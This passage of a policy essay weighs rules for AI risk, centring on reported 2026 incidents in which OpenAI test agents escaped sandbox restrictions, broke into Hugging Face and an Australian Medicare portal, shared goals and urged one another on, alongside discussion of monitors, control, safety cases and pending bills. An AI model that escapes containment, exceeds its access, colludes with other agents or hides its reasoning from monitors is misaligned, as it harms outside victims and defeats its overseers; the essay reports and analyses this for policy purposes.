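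Regulators can also start from a rule's cost and calculate how much risk it would have to remove to break even. At the DOT's value, before discounting, a $10 billion rule breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 480,000. That is about 1/1,800 of the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate. If the agency discounts at 7%, the rule would have to remove about 1/150 of that risk. Someone who accepts their estimate but opposes the rule therefore has to argue that it would achieve almost nothing, backfire, or cost far more than $10 billion once delays are counted. On Fodor's estimate, the same rule would have to remove two fifths of the risk even without discounting, so the low estimate is a sufficient objection by itself.

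## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about resilience and sector-based rules?

The value of a safety rule depends partly on how well society would cope without it. Resilience can protect people if somebody notices the trouble, the damage stays limited, events move slowly enough for a response to help, and the victims can recover. Meeting one condition can partly make up for failing another. In the Flash Crash, prices fell too fast for regulators to step in, but exchanges could undo the worst trades afterwards. If nobody can undo a harm, though, someone has to notice and stop it the first time.

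In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into the computers of outside organisations. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. These break-ins offer a test of the four conditions.

### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another, but they got around both restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Between 11 and 13 July, some of them looked for the test answers by breaking into dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Nobody had told them to do this, and it did not improve their scores. Most already had the answers they needed but had misjudged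 how OpenAI would mark the test.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked another agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

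| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Victim found out | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI traced it to its own models | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI notified the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Public found out | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September |

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing whether it came from a criminal or a runaway test. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences to work this way, whether or not the defender can identify the attacker.

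OpenAI noticed much later, although it had far more information. One of its teams had seen agents breaking the restrictions in late May. On 5 July, after agents caused an outage, security staff closed some of the holes the agents were using and let the tests resume. The people leading that response did not know what the other team had seen, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, 54 days after an agent first went online without permission. By then agents had also taken control of part of OpenAI's own research network. The company already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says the version it was using by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

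The delays were longer in the Medicare case. OpenAI discovered the breach by searching billions of past training and test runs, then took about four weeks to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). He said that the portal held non-sensitive statistics and that nobody believed the agent had seen personal information. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and a senior executive admitted to Australian lawmakers on 6 October that the company had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*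 (2026).

The 83-day delay between the break-in and the email seems to have done little damage, because the agent took some files and did not keep its access. The same delay could be disastrous if the harm grew over time. If an agent had released a malicious program that doubled its reach every week, that reach would have been about 3,700 times larger by the time OpenAI wrote to Canberra.

### Regulating development

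No sector regulator was responsible for preventing either breach. Nobody had sold the models to a hospital or a bank, and Services Australia had no authority over tests at an American company. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that no law covered the security of models that companies run internally.

OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face breach. California and New York require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but only if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, says that the version the legislature passed would have covered this breach, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws also don't specify what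 investigation must follow a report or what evidence the company must keep. These laws let companies keep quiet about any incident below the threshold, which is a serious gap for anyone who relies on resilience, because hospitals and software firms can't learn from near misses they never hear about.

MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, conclude that governments must now regulate how companies develop AI as well as how they release it. They argue that developers cannot yet ensure that a model will do what they intend, or guarantee that a test environment will contain a capable model, since every environment has weaknesses. The safe course would be to postpone dangerous experiments until better controls exist, but a company that waits while its rivals continue may permanently lose the race, so each company presses ahead. MacCarthy and Beier therefore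 want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientifically based protocols for AI research.

Their argument doesn't depend on a high estimate of catastrophe. They call the media frenzy about extinction after the incidents a distraction, and they base their case on break-ins that have already happened. Someone who agrees with Fodor's estimate of one in 200,000 could accept their argument. But it conflicts with ordinary technology regulation as its advocates usually describe it, which doesn't regulate AI development. Still, governments regulate how laboratories handle dangerous pathogens long before anyone has a product to sell, so rules for research are not as unusual as they may sound.

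The tests at OpenAI were a safety measure, which the company runs to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need. If a protocol made testing so burdensome that companies did less of it, they would know less about the models they released. A rule on how to run tests, such as physically disconnecting the riskiest ones from the internet, would avoid most of this problem because companies could still run them. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit safety systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that plants often physically cut such systems off from the internet, while OpenAI had left its test environment connected to a service for downloading software.

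A common protocol would also ease the race among the companies it covered, because none of them would lose ground to the others by being careful. It would not bind developers in other countries. Several proposals in the US Congress would fill part of the gap, but none is yet law.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan revised

The two best-known advocates of treating AI as a normal technology responded to the incidents on 14 September. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they had argued that people could keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. They had also expected the risks to arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit to three mistakes:

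- They paid too little attention to risks during development and testing.
- They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their models.
- They underestimated how fast AI could improve at cybersecurity, because they gave too little weight to how uneven its progress is. A model can advance quickly in one field and slowly in the next.

The second mistake is probably the most important for regulation. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan put the burden of proof on people who wanted to restrict developers, a position that is easier to defend if developers can be trusted to take simple precautions. OpenAI left its monitoring system switched off for tests of hacking ability, so regulators now have a concrete reason to ask companies for evidence that their precautions are in place. Admitting this mistake does not commit Kapoor and Narayanan to supporting licences.

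They also say much of their view has held up. They had predicted that AI would become dangerous gradually, so people would see problems coming. In their account, the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. The public reaction was fierce even though the damage was small, and they credit the AI safety community with keeping pressure on companies.

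They also still reject the idea that an agent acting against its developer's wishes is catastrophic in itself. They would identify each specific danger and build defences against it. The most urgent danger is cyberattack, because agents can carry out an entire attack without human help. They also want defences against biological and military risks.

Kapoor and Narayanan put more faith in control than in alignment. Alignment means training a model to pursue what its developers intend, while control means limiting and monitoring what it can do, whatever its goals. They say that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's experiments give this some support. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. But lax security was only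 part of the cause. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first treated the breach mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies because their tasks were hard.

Kapoor and Narayanan cautiously predict that control can keep up with more capable models. They say this depends on much more investment in control than companies have made so far.

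### Liability and company governance

Their first proposal is for lawmakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. Liability is unclear now because nobody at OpenAI ordered the break-ins. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were behind it, and its chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. Weil (2026) argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that the law would need three changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

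Clear liability would give developers a reason to pay for better test environments while leaving them free to choose how to improve them. It works best for medium-sized harms. The Medicare breach did so little measurable damage that a court might award very little for it. For very large harms, the problem is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets runs a test that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company should expect to pay at most $100 million, or 1% of that.

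Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want more than liability. They call for research on controlling more capable agents, tools that make known methods easy for companies to use, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They also want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, which they see as a key way to keep AI progress from outpacing safety.

The events at OpenAI are good evidence for this last proposal. The company had a warning in late May and a working monitor, but the warning did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. Since then it has written clearer rules on who can halt a run and who must approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules are sensible, but OpenAI made them for itself and can relax them. A standard with no legal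 force would have the same weakness, as does the accord that Trump signed with AI companies in September.

### Will warnings come in time?

The AI Futures Project expects far fewer chances to learn from mistakes. Before these incidents, its forecasters wrote that they wanted to be ready for a world in which people get "exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all." They think AI will soon speed up its own development, so a model much more capable than any earlier one could arrive before institutions have responded to the last warning.

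They also doubt that ordinary cybersecurity is the right model for handling a highly capable AI. A bank's security team can assume that its spam filter isn't secretly working for the attackers and that few criminals have the resources of a state. Spy agencies can assume neither, which is why they worry so much about their own staff's loyalty. The forecasters write that there is no defence if the AI systems on both sides are misaligned, since the two might cooperate.

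The Hugging Face case showed this problem on a small scale. Agents that OpenAI had intended to work separately shared their discoveries, divided up the work and adopted one another's goals. One agent paused because it doubted it was allowed to attack an outside company, then went ahead after another agent told it to. This should worry a company that uses one AI system to watch another. Some agents, however, recognised what the others were doing as unethical and left, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

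The evidence of 2026 favours Kapoor and Narayanan's view that small warnings do occur. But the AI Futures Project's fear is about the largest risk, and one could share it while expecting any number of smaller incidents first. MacCarthy and Beier quote Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, as saying that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and that she was not sure such a clear warning would come before it was too late.

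Warnings are also useless if nobody acts on them. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Anthropic disclosed in April that one of its models had gained unauthorised access, which it realised after the model emailed a researcher. The agent that broke into a government portal when asked about medical spending closely resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's example of an AI that steals paperclips when sent to the shop. It failed early and fairly harmlessly, as they had expected, but its developer took up to 54 days to find out.

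People also only know about the incidents that somebody noticed. These agents were bad at hiding and wrote down much of their reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. Many people in AI safety expect later models to learn to reason covertly. If they do, a drop in reported incidents could mean either that models misbehave less or that they have become better at hiding it.

### Cyber defence

Kapoor and Narayanan now consider it plausible that AI agents will give attackers an advantage over defenders. They aren't certain, but they think the evidence justifies urgent action.

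The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models on simulated company networks, has since provided more evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to compromise a small, weakly defended network. By 1 December, the institute had reported that two OpenAI models compromised its hardest network, without human help, in every run they completed. That network was hardened, and its designers had left no deliberate way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so 10,000 attempts at that price would cost about $1.7 million, which a well-funded criminal group could afford.

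The conditions favoured the attacking models. OpenAI's safeguards were off, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and no defenders were trying to stop them. The result is strong evidence that a well-built network is not enough by itself, but it doesn't show what would have happened if defenders had been watching.

The attack on Hugging Face shows what defenders will have to handle. The agents took about 17,600 actions, according to Fortune (2026), or two or three a minute over several days, and most of them failed. Hugging Face said that agents let an attacker try more routes and replace failed ones faster, and that they leave defenders with more evidence to interpret. People cannot read that much in time, so defenders will need AI too.

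Organizations that have to replace old software, such as hospitals, may not have long to do it. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that many people in the industry put open models three to six months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, anyone might be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027.

After the Hugging Face breach, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence, and many of them urged the US government not to ban open models. Advocates of resilience would welcome the tools. The same short timetable also supports some delay in releasing the most dangerous abilities, which would give defenders more time to fix their systems.

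Hasty repairs can break the systems they are meant to protect, and organisations everywhere have been rushing to fix flaws that AI has found. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI, but the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to urgent patching.

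One outage is weak evidence about patching in general, but it illustrates a dilemma. An organisation that spends a month testing each repair leaves the flaw open in the meantime, but if it installs the repair overnight it may shut down its own systems. Sector regulators can help, for instance by having hospitals and banks practise working without their main systems. But banks, airlines and government agencies use much of the same software, so a flaw or a bad repair could affect several sectors at once while each regulator saw only its own part.

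### From small incidents to catastrophe

None of these events came near a catastrophe. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models, and the direct result was some stolen data and a lot of repair work. The harm was limited and the victims could recover, in large part because the agents were seeking only test answers and spending figures. Booth notes that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether defences would limit the damage from a system trying to cause harm.

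The incidents also barely affect Vermeer's argument about extinction, because the agents of 2026 met none of his conditions, such as having extinction as an objective. They did show that AI systems can pursue goals nobody gave them, cooperate without permission and persist for days. These behaviours are more relevant to a loss of human control than to extinction by nuclear weapons or disease.

The absence of a catastrophe in 2026 is hardly any evidence that the risk is low. The 2026 expert panel's answers imply a yearly chance of about 1 in 450 that AI kills a tenth of humanity if progress is rapid, and about 1 in 5,600 if it is slow. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher rate a 49.95% chance after a year without a catastrophe. It would take nearly 1,500 such years to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower rate.

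## What rules suit a risk that may be low but cannot be measured?

Officials can't wait centuries to learn which estimate of the risk is right, so they have to write rules without a reliable probability. Sector rules alone would not cover AI development, and halting development would give up the benefits of better models to avoid a danger that may be tiny. Several proposals fall between these two options, and they differ mainly in what a developer has to show and who can stop the developer.

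### Risk limits and capability thresholds

Nobody can yet estimate the risk from a model well enough for a regulator to refuse every model above a stated limit. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use three measures. Training computation is easy to measure but a very poor guide to danger, so it should be used only to pick out models for closer examination. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide, so safeguards should apply when a model reaches a set capability threshold. The limit on risk should mainly help to set those thresholds.

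Biological weapons can serve as an example, with made-up numbers. Suppose a government decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people by more than 1 in 10,000. Analysts judge that one group seriously tries every ten years, and that a group with a working pathogen has a 1 in 10 chance of killing that many. If the model's help makes a group more likely to produce the pathogen by an amount p, the yearly chance of an attack rises by

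0.1 × 0.1 × p = p/100,

so p may be at most 1 percentage point. A laboratory trial would need well over a thousand volunteers to detect such a small difference. The developer therefore uses a substitute, such as a test of how well the model solves problems in laboratory work, and sets the capability threshold at the score where experts think p could reach 1 point. Above that score, the model needs safeguards. If they keep nine in ten attackers from getting the help, a model that could otherwise add 10 points would still meet the limit.

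Every number in this chain is a judgement. If a group tries every year, the permitted p falls to 0.1 points. The limit is even less settled. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. p would have to be 100,000 times smaller under the Swiss limit than under the British one. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeded a limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

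Writing the limit down in advance still helps, because a company can't then test a model and decide that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But the company could instead produce a suspiciously low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor evaluate each step, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, which would make the overall estimate harder to manipulate.

The method suits misuse better than loss of control, because analysts know something about terrorists and laboratories but could hardly fill in the chain of events for an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

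### ALARP without a number

In other industries, ALARP usually applies between two numerical limits, but a regulator could impose the duty without them. It would ask which further precautions were available and what they would have cost. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had a working monitor but was not running it on the tests involved. An inspector could conclude that running the monitor on those tests was reasonably practicable without taking a view on the probability of extinction.

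This works well for cheap precautions. For an expensive one, such as a six-month delay, the inspector has to judge whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which depends on a probability that no one can measure. Critics also call ALARP vague and say it makes companies too cautious. More seriously, ALARP without an upper limit never requires a developer to stop, even though taking every reasonable precaution could still leave the public with a 5% risk.

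### Safety cases for AI

With a safety case, the developer has to make the argument that its system is safe enough. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe three arguments that developers can use:

- The model is not capable of the harm.
- Safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it.
- The model is unlikely to attempt it.

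The argument from inability is probably the easiest to test, but it fails as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A safety case for Astra would have to rely on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour, but OpenAI's agents had got around safeguards and misbehaved that summer.

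A safety case may also leave out the danger that matters most. Touzet and colleagues point out that its purpose is to argue for a conclusion, whereas a risk model is meant to cover all routes to harm and estimate how likely each is. They want developers to build the risk model first and use it as evidence in the safety case. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

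How much a safety case restricts a developer depends on what the regulator can do with it. If the company only has to file it, the duty is a form of disclosure, which Narayanan and Kapoor could accept fairly easily. If the regulator can reject it and forbid the release, the duty amounts to a licensing requirement. The regulator would then need to decide how strong the evidence must be, since no developer can prove that its system is safe.

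### Firm guarantees against the worst events

Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to rule out the worst events and estimate the likelihood of the rest, as older industries do. In one version of their proposal, developers model the risks, independent experts audit the work, and a regulator compares the results with a fixed limit before certifying an AI model.

Developers can't guarantee how a current model will behave, because its inner workings come from training and engineers don't design them part by part. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI whose safety people can prove. In the meantime, firm rules can cover the equipment around the model. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

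A rule that a model must stay offline during training suits a risk that nobody can measure, because an inspector can check compliance without estimating any probability. But each rule of this kind blocks only some routes to harm. This one does nothing once customers have connected the model to their email and bank accounts.

### What developers promise now

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed to say at what point severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, assessed the safety frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups, using a seven-level scale from 0 to 100%. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". Two researchers gave the scores and two others reviewed them.

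| Part of the framework | Median | Best company | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Meta scored highest for defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, with only 22%. OpenAI followed with 16% and xAI with 13%. xAI described the harm it wanted to avoid as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI described it as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither gave the probability of such harm that it would accept. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment because it considered its misalignment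 thresholds exploratory.

Companies' promises to halt development were also weak. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that company policies share, but no company scored above 50% for its commitment. Companies also mostly judge themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

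The assessment covers what companies wrote, not what they did, and it predates the framework Anthropic adopted in February 2026. It also uses SaferAI's own standard, which comes from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a paper that shares authors with the assessment. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which ranked third. A different group might have given higher total scores. The finding about risk tolerance is more robust, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability.

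The last column of the table would help a regulator applying ALARP, because a developer can't easily argue that a precaution is impracticable when a competitor has already promised to take it. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires more of the companies that sign it. They must set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk and justify them. Normally this means defining measurable levels of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one level the model has not reached, and allowing a safety margin. Probability estimates are optional. A company should proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend, except that the company chooses the limit.

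California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the Californian and European rules. The company's separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

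On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These safety cases have to satisfy only OpenAI, while a British nuclear operator has to satisfy an outside regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation.

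OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This should make OpenAI's safety cases more credible, though the arrangement is a voluntary pilot.

### Who must prove what before a release?

Three proposals in the US Congress would turn parts of this into law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

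| Proposal | Who tests the model | What the developer must show before release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard to meet |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Enough to obtain the government's approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | That the model meets federal safety standards |

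Under the FRONTIER Act, the burden would in practice fall largely on the government, which would need grounds for blocking a model even though there would be no federal standard for the model to fail. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version, which required independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, and was meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in force, as would the other two proposals.

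The MONITOR Act would put the burden on developers, who could not sell a model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, passing the Act would give an existing system a legal basis and public rules, which is a smaller step than introducing licences from scratch.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government itself would test models, both before a company's staff could use them and before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing, limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of development. These last powers matter because the 2026 breaches happened during training and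 testing, so a check before deployment would have come too late.

A legal burden of proof has little effect unless someone can examine the proof. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a similar blueprint, warns that an approval requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. The blueprint relies on private assessors, who would need time to become established. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent, which favours the SAFE AI Act's approach. The institute also wants liability for severe harms, so that breaching the other duties has consequences, but considers liability the hardest part to define.

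### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk magazine with members of the AI Futures Project, who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about very fast AI progress. The two groups agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI systems should not control critical systems, and that governments should be able to follow what AI companies were doing. They supported transparency, auditing and reporting. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be bad, and that strong artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

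Many of the same measures appeal to people who worry mainly about present harms such as surveillance. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, recommend more technical expertise in government, better ways of measuring AI, outside audits, clear liability, and a public system that tracks incidents and has powers to investigate them. They suggest a body to oversee AI auditors, like the one that supervises auditors of American public companies. They also suggest that government agencies could buy certain AI systems only if an outside auditor had certified them.

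These measures help whichever forecast is right, because they produce evidence and give companies reasons to be careful. The two sides disagree about whether governments should use that evidence to stop someone from building or releasing a model. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences and bans on open models, while someone who expects AI to speed up its own development has reason to want that development slowed. The joint statement narrows this disagreement somewhat, since both sides want to know when AI is doing much of its own research.

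### Would the measures suit a risk of 0.01%, or of 5%?

A 0.01% risk of extinction by 2100 amounts to 34,000 expected American deaths, worth about $480 billion before discounting at the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. A $1 billion measure would pay for itself if it removed 1/480 of the risk. That risk is within the upper limits used by British nuclear inspectors but above the levels at which they stop pressing for improvements, so they would still ask for any that were reasonably practicable.

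If the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 5%, meeting the British limit for an accident that kills 100 or more people would require removing more than 98% of that risk. Six independent measures that each halved the risk would bring it almost exactly to the limit. In this table, "enough" means enough on its own.

| Measure | Worthwhile at 0.01%? | Enough at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Yes, they are cheap and help with ordinary harms | No, someone must act on the warning |
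| Government expertise and better tests | Yes | No, they inform decisions but prevent nothing |
| Published frameworks and outside audits | Yes, for the largest developers | No, a company can publish a weak framework |
| Cyber defences and DNA screening | Yes, they also stop human attackers | No, a capable system might get past them |
| Clear liability | Yes | No, no company could pay for a catastrophe |
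| ALARP without a number | Yes, for inexpensive precautions | No, it sets no upper limit |
| Capability thresholds informed by a risk limit | Yes, if testing is quick | No, tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail |
| Safety cases without a power to refuse | Yes, if they are brief | No |
| Firm rules for containing dangerous tests | Yes | No, they don't cover release |
| Licences | Only if they cause almost no delay | Possibly, if the regulator refuses weak cases |
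| Restrictions on open models | A short delay perhaps, a ban probably not | No, developers' own systems remain |
| Limits on the pace of development | Probably not | No, but they could give other measures time to work |

Whether licences and limits on pace are justified depends on how much harm delay would do. If AI would halve American deaths as soon as developers released it, the generous assumption used earlier, each day's delay would lead to about 4,100 more deaths. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.01%, a delay of more than eight days would cause more deaths than removing the entire risk would prevent. If the risk is 5%, removing a tenth of it would justify a delay of more than a year. The two sides could therefore agree fully on how licences work and still disagree about whether to have them, because they estimate the risk differently.

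A legislature could pass the inexpensive measures now and make the costly ones depend on a trigger, as the space agencies do for asteroids. The trigger for AI could be a capability, such as a model's ability to do most of the work of developing its successor. The regulator would need its powers and staff before a model reached that point. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028.
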